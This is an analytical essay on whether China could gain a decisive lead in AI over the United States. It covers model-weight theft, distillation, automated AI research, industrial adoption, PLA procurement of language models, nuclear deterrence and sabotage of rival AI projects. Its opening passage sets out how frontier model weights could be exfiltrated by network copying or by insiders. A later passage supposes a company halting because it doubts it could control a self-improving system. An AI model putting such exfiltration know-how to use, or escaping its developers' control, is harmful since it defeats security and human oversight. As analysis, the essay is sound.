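Theft, unlike distillation, would give a follower the model itself, even one that its owner has never released. The thieves would need access to the servers where the weights are stored, a way to get a very large file out unnoticed, and enough chips to run the model.

A model's large file size makes it harder to steal over a network. *AI 2027* puts its fictional model at several terabytes. Three terabytes is 24 trillion bits, which takes less than seven hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the company limits all traffic leaving those servers to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 28 days, which gives the company more time to notice. The limit is useless against an employee who walks out with a storage drive, or against spies who have bribed the person who sets it.

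The public evidence concerns secrets less important than model weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. The case shows that insiders can take valuable material, but it doesn't show that anyone can take a frontier model's weights. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that stealing weights would be almost trivial, but companies have had strong reasons to improve their security since then.

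If China stole the best American model, it would match American model quality on the day of the theft. With one seventh of the compute, it could run only about one seventh as many copies, and the Americans would go on to train a successor. The benefit would last about as long as the stolen model stayed current, which was a few months at the pace of 2026. Theft matters more if the stolen model can do AI research, because the model would then speed up China's later work. To turn parity into a lead, China would still need better methods of its own or a halt in American progress.

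### An American slowdown

The United States might choose to stop advancing the frontier. Anthropic has argued that AI able to build its own successors without human help is dangerous enough to justify limiting the speed of frontier development. There is also political pressure. Rhodium Group notes that the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections amid a growing backlash against new data centres.

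If American companies keep training stronger models but delay releasing them, Chinese developers will have nothing new to distil. The gap on public benchmarks will shrink while the real gap grows, so published scores will make China look closer to the frontier than it is.

If the Americans really stopped training stronger models, China could get ahead, but more slowly than the present gap suggests. If Chinese developers were six months behind and moved at half the old American pace without new American models to learn from, they would need a year to catch up. The Americans would still have their chips and could resume training when they saw China catching up. China could gain a decisive advantage only if the pause lasted well over a year and the US government kept to it while watching its lead disappear.

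Supporters of a slowdown have seen this problem. According to Rhodium Group, if Anthropic is right about the danger, the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down at the same time, which is an argument for very strict technology controls. This position is coherent, but it also suits Anthropic, because the controls would hurt its competitors. The same reasoning makes a long, unilateral American pause unlikely. An accident serious enough to make the public demand a pause might change that, but it would probably frighten Beijing too.

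### A crisis over Taiwan

A blockade or war could cut off the factories in Taiwan where TSMC makes Nvidia's newest chips. The United States receives most of the world's AI chips, so it would lose the most. China would keep making its own, which is why some people expect such a crisis to favour Beijing.

But the chips already in American data centres would keep running. If 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, the country will gain about 17 million H100-equivalents that year. Huawei's estimated output for the same year is 880,000, and at that rate it would need 19 years to make as many. Even on Epoch AI's optimistic forecast, Huawei would not reach 12 to 18 million a year until 2030. China would overtake the United States only if the Americans went without new chips for about three or four years and Chinese factories expanded on schedule during a blockade or a war.

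Neither is likely. TSMC also has factories in Arizona, and the American government would spend very heavily to expand production there. China would lose the American chips that its companies buy, smuggle or rent, and probably much of the foreign equipment and material its own factories need. A Taiwan crisis is more plausible as a way to stop the gap from widening. That could still tempt a government that otherwise expected to lose the race, which is one reason a large American lead might make war more likely.

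### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated research could make every other route more or less important. Rhodium Group describes a spectrum from using AI to write code and make better use of chips, which laboratories have done for years, to models building their successors without human intervention, which is not yet possible. Rhodium Group's central question is whether full automation would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or have gradual effects.

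A small model shows what the answer depends on. AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so the speed of research should rise with effective compute. On the other hand, ideas become harder to find as methods improve. If C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, then

growth rate of A = k × (C × A)^a / A^b

where k is a constant, a measures how much more effective compute speeds up research, and b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

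If a is greater than b, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and the developer with more compute extends its lead without limit. A lead of three months could then be decisive. If a is smaller than b, growth slows down, and the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's settles at R^(a/(b − a)), where R is the ratio of their physical compute. With R = 7, a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the efficiency ratio is 7^0.5, or about 2.6, so the leader would have more than 18 times the follower's effective compute (7 × 2.6) instead of seven times. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but even in the slower one automated research widens the gap, provided neither side can copy the other.

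Copying would also become harder at the worst time for a Chinese developer trying to catch up. A company whose best model does its research has good reason to use that model privately for a while before selling access, and the Chinese developer couldn't distil it during that time.

A follower could still catch up at the hard limits that *AI 2027* expects progress to reach eventually. The gradual version that Jensen Huang expects would also suit China, for the reasons that Dean gives. A follower might even get access to the leader's automated researcher. According to the three American agencies, MiniMax already used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, Chinese laboratories approach parity partly because they can still use American models for their research. If American companies sell their automated researchers to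 everyone, they give up part of their lead, although a customer with few chips of its own can test fewer of the ideas those researchers produce.

The most favourable case for China combines automated research with an American pause. An American company might build a system that can improve itself, doubt that it could control the next version, and stop. A Chinese laboratory a few months behind could then reach the same point with its own system, or with a stolen copy of the American one, and decide to continue.

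## Gaining the lead through industry, energy and adoption

Even if China's AI is a few months behind America's, China could still come out ahead if it uses that AI far more widely and earns enough from it to outspend the US later. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), Washington expects the strongest models to bring a lasting strategic advantage, while Beijing expects more from adoption, scale and AI built into physical machines. *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain it* (Choyleva, 2026) suggests that for Asia, wide deployment may matter more than who has the smartest new model.

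For this route to decide the AI transition, the gains from using AI have to pay for better AI.

### From cheap models to more chips

China's route to the lead starts with price. China Innovation Watch (2026) puts the cost of running DeepSeek's V3.2 model at production scale at about one twenty-fifth that of GPT-5.4. At that price a company or a city government can use a model on jobs that are each worth very little, such as checking a photograph of every weld, replanning a lorry's route whenever an order changes or sorting permit applications.

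The next step is to let AI run machines. In *工业智能创新发展报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) expects factories to have such systems within three to five years. A model would propose a plan, a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the factory) would test it, and AI agents would carry it out. The academy's goal is a factory that runs with almost no people and can switch products without changing the production line. The carmaker BYD already uses AI in battery research, design, manufacturing and self-driving systems, according to China Daily (2025).

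If this works, the same workforce produces more, including more robots. Companies make larger profits, the state collects more tax, and the machines record data that developers can use to train better control software. Some of the money goes into chips and chip factories, so China can run more AI, and the cycle repeats.

The link between output and income is weak. Extra goods bring in money only if someone buys them, and Chinese industry used just 74.4 per cent of its capacity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Fourth Quarter of 2025*. Price wars also pass much of the gain to customers. More car factories do nothing to relieve China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which money can't fix quickly.

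### Power, robots and minerals

China had 4,160 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, 10.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That means it added about 409 gigawatts in twelve months, roughly three-quarters of it solar and wind. Demand has not kept up with capacity. The average plant ran for 214 fewer hours in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the larger producers generated only 1.8 per cent more electricity.

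China therefore has far more power than its chips can use. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, Huawei's entire 2026 output of AI chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts. If the new plants averaged only a fifth of their rated capacity, they would still supply more than sixty times that amount. Huawei's chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, but far less than sixty times as much. Cheap power will help China a great deal if its chip supply ever catches up. Until then, electricity is mainly a problem for the United States, and JPMorganChase lists the widening energy gap as a constraint on the American lead in hardware.

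China's lead in robots is more useful today. It installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total, compared with almost 38,500 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of the robots installed in China. The electronics industry installed the most, followed by carmakers and by metal and machinery companies, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

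Relative to its workforce, China is less automated than these totals suggest. The Robot Report gives it 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. That leaves plenty of room for growth, but the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029. Even at 10 per cent, annual installations would take more than seven years to double, whereas in Dean's story of a Chinese victory the whole stock of robots doubles every month.

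China has leverage over manufacturers in other countries because it refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that many robot motors need. JPMorganChase describes a Chinese "stranglehold" on critical-mineral supply chains and reports that Washington has been reluctant to retaliate in trade disputes while it depends on them. China can use this leverage to deter tighter chip controls or slow a rival's construction, but each use gives its customers another reason to pay for refineries elsewhere.

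### How much companies really use AI

Targets such as those in AI Plus show what Beijing wants, so evidence of a Chinese lead in adoption has to come from counts of current use, which differ enormously. Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026) gives the industry ministry's figure for larger manufacturers that use any kind of AI. Ma Shurui and Wang Haiyue's *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (2026) gives a state research centre's figure for those that use large models. China Daily cites a much higher estimate from the market research company IDC, and Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy KPMG. For the United States, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers businesses of every size, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* breaks the same survey down by size.

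| Companies counted | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Chinese manufacturers, any AI, first half of 2026 | over 30% | Yicai |
| Larger Chinese manufacturers, large models, first half of 2026 | 10.6% | Ma and Wang |
| Chinese industrial companies, large models and agents, 2025 | 47.5% | China Daily |
| Surveyed Chinese companies, AI agents in their technology departments, 2026 | 81% | Xinhua |
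| US businesses of all sizes, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees, same period | about 37% | Digital Watch |

IDC's figure for 2025 is more than four times the official one for 2026. IDC may have surveyed mostly large, digitally advanced companies, or counted small trials. The official figure of 10.6 per cent is probably the better guide, because it is low even though Chinese officials have good reason to publish a high one.

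*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, a December 2026 commentary, asserts that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. KPMG's survey, in which the global figure was only 69 per cent, supports this, but official statistics do not. Larger Chinese manufacturers and large American companies report similar rates, though the two surveys define AI use differently and cover different industries. According to China Innovation Watch, 54.6 per cent of individuals in the United States use generative AI, compared with 42.8 per cent in China. China may overtake the United States, but as of 2026 there is little evidence of the adoption lead on which this route depends.

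Companies also have to benefit from the AI they use. In a Deloitte survey of 205 executives in China, almost half said returns were below expectations, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). American companies have similar trouble. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, a July 2026 paper, finds that companies with deeper adoption do not uniformly earn more per employee, although this may be because less productive companies are keener to try AI.

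*From the firm- to the application-level*, a November 2026 review, includes one study in which AI raised labour productivity by about 4 per cent in European and American companies. If China got that gain everywhere and the United States got none, the difference would be worth about a year of Chinese economic growth. The review also includes evidence that older American factories lose money on AI at first and gain later, so poor returns today may understate future gains. China's factories may be well placed to make those gains. Ma and Wang report that 69.5 per cent of manufacturers have already digitised production. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, a 2025 study of listed Chinese companies, links the returns from AI to how ready an industry is for it.

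### Whether a lead fades or feeds itself

Most technological leads shrink because competitors copy the leader. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma asks when an AI lead would grow instead. He distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start, from a decisive economic advantage, in which the gap keeps widening by itself and the follower can do nothing to close it in time.

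His model tracks how far a leader is ahead in the quality of its AI (x) and in how widely it deploys that AI (z). Both gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity. Leaving out hardware for the moment, they change each year as follows:

change in x = βz − fx

change in z = ρx − sz

Here f and s are the rates at which the two gaps shrink through copying and catch-up. β measures how much wide use improves the AI, for example through data and experience, and ρ measures how much improving the AI increases its use. If f is 0.14, a quality gap with nothing to sustain it halves in about five years.

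When βρ is greater than fs, the lead reinforces itself, which Sytsma calls a flywheel. In one of his examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and f and s are both 0.2, so βρ is 0.81, fs is 0.04, and the gap widens. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and f and s are both 0.25, so βρ is 0.005, fs is 0.0625, and the follower catches up.

A lead can also reinforce itself in two other ways. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, f becomes negative and the quality gap grows even if deployment contributes nothing. If a hardware shortage limits deployment, the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware, deploy more AI, learn from it and earn still more. This reinvestment loop is the closest match to the Chinese industrial route.

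Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The lead faded in about a fifth of them, and in half of them the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares aren't probabilities, because they reflect his assumption in most runs that research reinforces itself. He drew the strength of this effect evenly from a range in which 62.5 per cent of the values are positive.

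Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing research, 80 depended on the reinvestment loop and two on the flywheel. The range he used implies that about 2,500 runs had self-reinforcing research and about 1,500 did not. Roughly 78 per cent of runs with it therefore reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of runs without it. In runs where the gap widened but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader ended only 30 per cent richer on average, so an economy can pull away for 20 years without becoming dominant.

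### Better models against a larger industrial base

Sytsma gives one side the head start in everything, but his equations also work when each side leads in something. Suppose American AI is better, China uses AI more widely, chips are plentiful, and both gaps fade at the same rate. If the flywheel is strong enough to turn, China wins when

China's deployment lead ÷ America's quality lead > √(ρ/β)

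with both leads measured as logarithms. If American AI is 20 per cent better and China deploys 50 per cent more of it, the left side is 0.41 / 0.18, or about 2.2. China would then pull ahead unless ρ was about five times β or more. The claim that a country can win with nearly as good AI is therefore coherent, and a modest lead in adoption could be enough.

China meets few of these conditions now. The adoption figures show no lead of 50 per cent, and chips are scarce. When hardware limits deployment, Sytsma's model uses the deployment a country's hardware can support instead of the deployment the country wants. The United States has at least six times as much compute as China, so in that case it leads in both quantities that drive the loop. It also reinvests heavily. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025.

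The model treats hardware as a single quantity, which obscures the strongest argument for China gaining the lead. AI that writes software or does research needs chips, but AI that builds things also needs robots, motors and electricity. If physical work becomes the bottleneck, China leads in the inputs that are scarce. Chinese factories would also produce data for training robots, which should make β larger for physical tasks. It is much less clear that records from a car plant would make AI better at AI research.

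A Chinese lead built this way would also be easier to stop. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times richer, with measures including chip controls and supply-chain restrictions. At medium strength, these measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 per cent of cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 6.2 per cent of cases with it. The United States could therefore still interrupt a Chinese industrial boom fairly late, but China could do little about American research once it had started to accelerate itself.

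### Whether superior AI could build the factories

A country with much better AI might not stay short of factories for long. Its systems could design plants that are simpler to build, convert car factories, guide inexperienced workers through each task and use the first robots to build more robots. If so, China's industrial base would give it little advantage over a United States with superintelligence, because the Americans could build their own.

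Physical construction is slow. Sytsma uses industry estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. New factories need power lines, machine tools with their own supply chains, and experienced technicians whose knowledge is partly unwritten. China could also delay construction by withholding minerals. But better AI or a determined government could shorten the part of the delay that comes from permits and design work, so these estimates, which reflect current construction times, may be far too long for a world with superintelligence.

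Robot installations give a rough idea of how long China's industrial base might keep it ahead. If the United States doubled its installations every year while China's grew by 10 per cent, it would match China's annual rate in under four years. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together already install about 130,000 robots a year, and on the same assumptions they would match China in less than two years. Doubling every year would be extraordinary, since the International Federation of Robotics expects world installations to grow by about 7 per cent a year between 2026 and 2029, but growth would be extraordinary if the objection is right.

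China could use those years to catch up in AI. Because a model can be copied in hours and an industry takes years, the country with the factories has the easier task as long as it stays within a few months of the frontier. That advantage disappears if American companies keep their best systems to themselves and those systems accelerate research. China would then be a few years ahead in robots while the American lead in AI grew.

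On present evidence, industry, energy and adoption give China a strong position but not a decisive advantage. They would make it rich, hard to coerce and able to do serious harm to other countries. Even a hundredfold lead in income would not show that China could dictate to a nuclear-armed rival, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance turns into military or political dominance. The industrial base would matter most if China and its rival reached superintelligence at about the same time, because China could turn the AI's designs into machines sooner.

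## From commercial AI to military advantage

To impose its will on other countries, China would have to turn its lead in AI into power, above all military power. The party-state's main tool for this is military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and defence research, companies and procurement. So far, the policy has given the People's Liberation Army (PLA) many small AI projects and easy access to Chinese language models. Decisive advantage would also require a way to counter American nuclear weapons, and the United States might attack if a Chinese project came close to developing one.

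### How civilian technology reaches the army

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and defence sectors since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) write that Beijing wants civilian technology to flow into the armed forces and new suppliers to compete with the state conglomerates that have long dominated Chinese arms-making. Officials have used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, but their goals for the defence sector have stayed the same.

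In 2017 Xi became chair of a new Party commission to oversee the policy. The industry ministry runs seven universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", that do weapons research with the PLA. Beijing has an industrial park for companies that sell to both civilian and military markets, and provincial governments invest in such companies.

A PLA unit usually gets technology through an ordinary purchase. The PLA publishes a request, companies bid, and the winner delivers. A small public contract can lead to better-paid ones that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition, so companies bid even when little money is at stake. Chengdu JOUAV, which has sold its drones and sensors to customers in 40 countries, won 12 AI-related contracts in two years, mostly for drones and related equipment.

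Sichuan Tengden was one of the first companies outside the state sector known to have supplied the PLA with a complete weapon. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded the company in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested in it. Tengden then sold the PLA Rocket Force its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, which the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

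Language models can move from commercial to military use more directly. Because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish their models' weights, a military unit or its contractor can download a model, install it on servers with no internet connection and adapt it to military documents. The developer doesn't have to agree or even know.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They counted 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners, and looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of these reported no state ownership, but state companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties were 11 of the 15 largest winners. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state maker of military electronics, won 90.

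| Type of winner | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The companies that reported no state ownership therefore won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money, as far as the published prices show. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these companies almost certainly have indirect ties to the state. The group includes any company that doesn't say the state owns it, so Tengden belongs there despite its provincial investors. So does iFlytek Digital, the only company in the group to win 20 contracts. Its parent, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, gave up its shares in 2021, but the new owners included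 iFlytek executives.

Companies without reported state ownership won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and state companies won 63 per cent. These similar rates are weak evidence of real competition, because the notices list only the three most competitive bids and the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least twice.

The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, only around a thousandth of Chinese military spending. But the PLA published 1,249 notices between May and December 2024, up 20 per cent from 1,039 in the same months of 2023 (the study gives 16 per cent).

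### What the PLA asks for

Another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026), examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software that combines sonar, satellite and drone data to find ships and submarines. It also wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, predict unrest from news and social media, and generate deepfakes from a library of recordings. Many requests concern areas where the United States is strong, especially submarines and satellites.

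The PLA also wants AI to advise its commanders, partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' decisions. Some units asked for Nvidia or AMD chips, which supports the American argument that chip controls have military value.

None of the requests is for a major weapon. Most have small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, so the PLA is probably trying out prototypes. Buying this way lets the PLA drop bad ideas quickly, but many requests exclude companies less than three years old.

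These records show only the requests that the PLA is willing to publish. They leave out classified purchases, which probably include the most important systems. They don't show whether a supplier delivered, whether the product worked, or whether any unit still uses it. A public request for submarine-detecting software could mean that the PLA is making progress or that its usual suppliers have failed. Probasco and colleagues also included some requests that mention large amounts of data without clearly involving AI. Other researchers can't easily check these choices, because the requests are no longer online and the study omits references to them.

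### Chinese language models on military networks

More recent records name particular language models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes purchasing notices that two committees of the US House of Representatives cited that November:

- In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network.
- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek.
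- In May it consulted suppliers on a project to build software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, all without internet access.
- In July it wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, and DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise attacks and defence.

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. In a letter about Nvidia, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China describes DeepSeek as "now integrated into People's Liberation Army (PLA) systems". The notices make this plausible, but requests to install DeepSeek don't prove that the PLA relies on it.

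The committees also reported, according to IANS, that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and they did not say what the visitors discussed. The unit would have good reason to be interested in Zhipu, because an American developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee found that the company's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

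Chinese military researchers have also trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

Access to these models does not put the PLA ahead of the American military, which can buy better American ones. China could still gain an advantage by deploying its models sooner. Probasco and colleagues warn that strong American AI companies do not guarantee that the American military will be better at deploying AI.

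### "Intelligentized" warfare

PLA doctrine describes modernisation as a progression from mechanisation (better machines) through "informatization" (networks and data) to "intelligentization" (using AI and related technologies to interpret that data and act on it). Xi made intelligentization a major priority in 2020, according to *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The PLA had already invested heavily in drone swarms and large reconnaissance drones before the war in Ukraine.

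Chinese strategists think of an enemy's forces as a system that depends on its communications, sensors and command posts. They aim to paralyse the system by striking those parts instead of wearing down the whole force. AI is supposed to find the weak points and shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it.

The US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM 2025) describes how this might work in a war over Taiwan. Long-range drones would search for ships and missile batteries and pass the targets to armed drones. The PLA would use enough drones that it could absorb heavy losses. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed some of this equipment, including underwater drones and autonomous aircraft that fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

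None of this requires AGI, although two military professors discussed AGI in PLA Daily in 2025. Good image recognition, reliable networks and cheap drones would make the PLA much more capable, and China's industrial capacity would help replace losses. Such a force might keep the American navy away from Taiwan. That would be a major military advantage, but it would not let Beijing dictate terms to Washington on AI or other issues.

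### The nuclear obstacle

To dictate terms, China would have to be able to threaten the United States without fearing retaliation. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, calls nuclear deterrence central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Each knew that if it attacked, the other could destroy it in a second strike. AI would have to remove China's certainty that the United States could retaliate in this way.

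*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses the "wonder-weapons" that forecasters imagine. AGI might carry out a cyberattack that disarms the enemy completely, locate all its nuclear weapons, or outthink its commanders. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that a gap in AI could undermine deterrence by making a nuclear strike on the other side's nuclear forces (a counterforce attack) more likely to succeed.

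The attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly. Suppose ten American missile submarines are at sea and China has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one before it fires. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If the chance for each is 99 per cent, the chance of sinking all ten rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves about one chance in ten that at least one submarine survives with up to 20 missiles. Missile defence has the same problem. If the United States launches 500 warheads, a shield that stops 99 per cent of them lets five through.

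The submarine calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. In practice, a sensor that made the ocean transparent would find every submarine, and one with a hidden flaw might miss them all. The outcome would then depend on whether the technology worked, which China could not fully test without starting the war.

Superintelligence might meet this standard, and no argument about today's technology can rule that out. But a secret weapon is of little use for coercion, because the other side has to believe it works. If China revealed its weapon, the United States could hide its forces better or prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack. Launching on warning would make deterrence harder to defeat and an accidental war more likely.

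Experts also disagree about how much AGI would change. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether it would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. Neither possibility clearly favours China. If many groups gained the means to cause mass destruction, even a dominant state would have trouble ending the dangerous period.

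Nuclear weapons limit American ambitions in the same way. China is enlarging its arsenal, according to CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025). Those weapons would help protect China from domination even if the United States reached superintelligence first.

### Slow fielding and an army in turmoil

A lead in AI has no military value until the armed forces can use it. A laboratory can train a better model in months, but new sensors, interceptors and drones have to be designed, tested and built, and crews have to learn to use them. The PLA's target date for a fully intelligentized force is 2035, according to T2COM. If a Chinese laboratory led by six months, its rivals could have equally good AI long before most of the new weapons were ready. Cyber operations are the main exception because they need no factory, so a sudden Chinese lead would probably affect American computer networks before it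 affected the balance of forces at sea.

The PLA would also have to absorb the technology while Xi is replacing its leaders. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the Politburo expelled two top generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the Party and the armed forces in September 2026. Zhang had been Xi's deputy on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Five of the commission's seven seats were vacant, and one analyst did not expect Xi to fill them before the Party congress in late 2027. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reports that the only general left on the commission joined the Politburo in October. Newly promoted generals have taken over key commands, but in August many other senior posts appeared to be held by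 acting or unconfirmed officers, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

Zhang was also the most senior officer with combat experience, which he gained in the 1979 border war with Vietnam, the last time China did any real fighting. Ruby Osman, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, told The Straits Times that upheaval on this scale would probably cause problems for complex operations such as a full-scale Taiwan campaign, although the PLA had shielded its routine work. But Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official, said that removing corrupt officers makes the forces more effective. Both could be right. Corruption in missile procurement, one of the first targets of the crackdown, could leave an army with missiles that don't work.

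Good AI advice could partly make up for the PLA's inexperience, which is one reason the PLA wants it. But the systems would have to learn from exercises, simulations and other countries' wars, because there is almost no modern data on how Chinese forces perform in combat. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too much on such systems could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. A purge may make overreliance more likely, because an officer who overrules the system and is wrong has more to fear than one who follows it.

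Inexperience matters less the more AI changes war, since no army has fought with superintelligence. The purges and slow fielding are therefore good reasons to doubt that China could turn a short lead into dominance in the late 2020s, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could do so in the late 2030s.

### Attacking a project before it succeeds

The delay between building a powerful system and fielding the weapons it makes possible would also give rivals time to act. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. The danger is greater if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Fear of domination is enough to prompt an attack, so Washington could start a war over an advantage that China would never have gained.

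Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the American think tank CNAS, has said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including military strikes on data centres.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the same danger could keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If every state knows that its rivals will sabotage any aggressive bid to dominate through AI, none has much reason to make one. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think AI projects aimed at dominance are relatively easy to disrupt, and that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. They would combine this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists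 and other rogue actors, and with ordinary economic and military competition.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on its own estimate of how close a foreign project is to success. Nuclear deterrence instead threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. CNAS points out that AGI might not arrive at one identifiable moment and that outsiders might not be able to observe it. If so, Washington could miss a real bid for dominance or bomb a data centre that was training a commercial chatbot.

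A simple inequality describes the choice. Let p be the chance, in Washington's view, that the Chinese project will bring decisive advantage, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, L the harm of losing and C the expected cost of attacking. An attack looks worthwhile when

p × s × L > C

Suppose L is 100 and an attack has a 50% chance of working. If it also has a 20% chance of starting a war as bad as losing, C is 20, and Washington would attack once p rose above 0.4. A cyberattack has a lower C, so it becomes attractive at a much lower p, but it also achieves less because engineers can often restart a damaged training run from a saved copy.

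Beijing could reduce s by spreading its chips over many sites, raise C by threatening retaliation, and reduce p by letting foreign inspectors in. Dispersal and threats would protect a project whether or not it aimed at dominance, but inspection would help only if the project had nothing to hide. China could also retaliate without nuclear weapons. Probasco and colleagues cite the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon hacking campaigns as signs that China can already spy on American telecommunications and might be able to disrupt critical infrastructure.

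An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence can't work for AGI. If the first country to build AGI wins everything, each rival will launch an unfinished and unsafe system to keep the other from getting there first, even when the risk of extinction is high. This follows only if leaders think losing the race is about as bad as extinction. A government that expected its nuclear weapons to preserve its independence would have good reason to wait for a safer system.

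Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more hopeful. They doubt that the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers, and they think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would serve every country better than racing. Such deterrence would be stable only if each government knew which actions the other would treat as a bid for dominance. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, where the two governments could begin to settle which actions those are.

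MAIM applies at least as much to the United States, whose companies are ahead and whose largest data centres are obvious targets. If China took the lead, its most dangerous period would come after Washington recognised the threat but before the PLA had the weapons to protect the project. Merging China's laboratories at one large site might shorten that period, but it would also give American planners a single target.

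## How Chinese models are made to follow "core socialist values"

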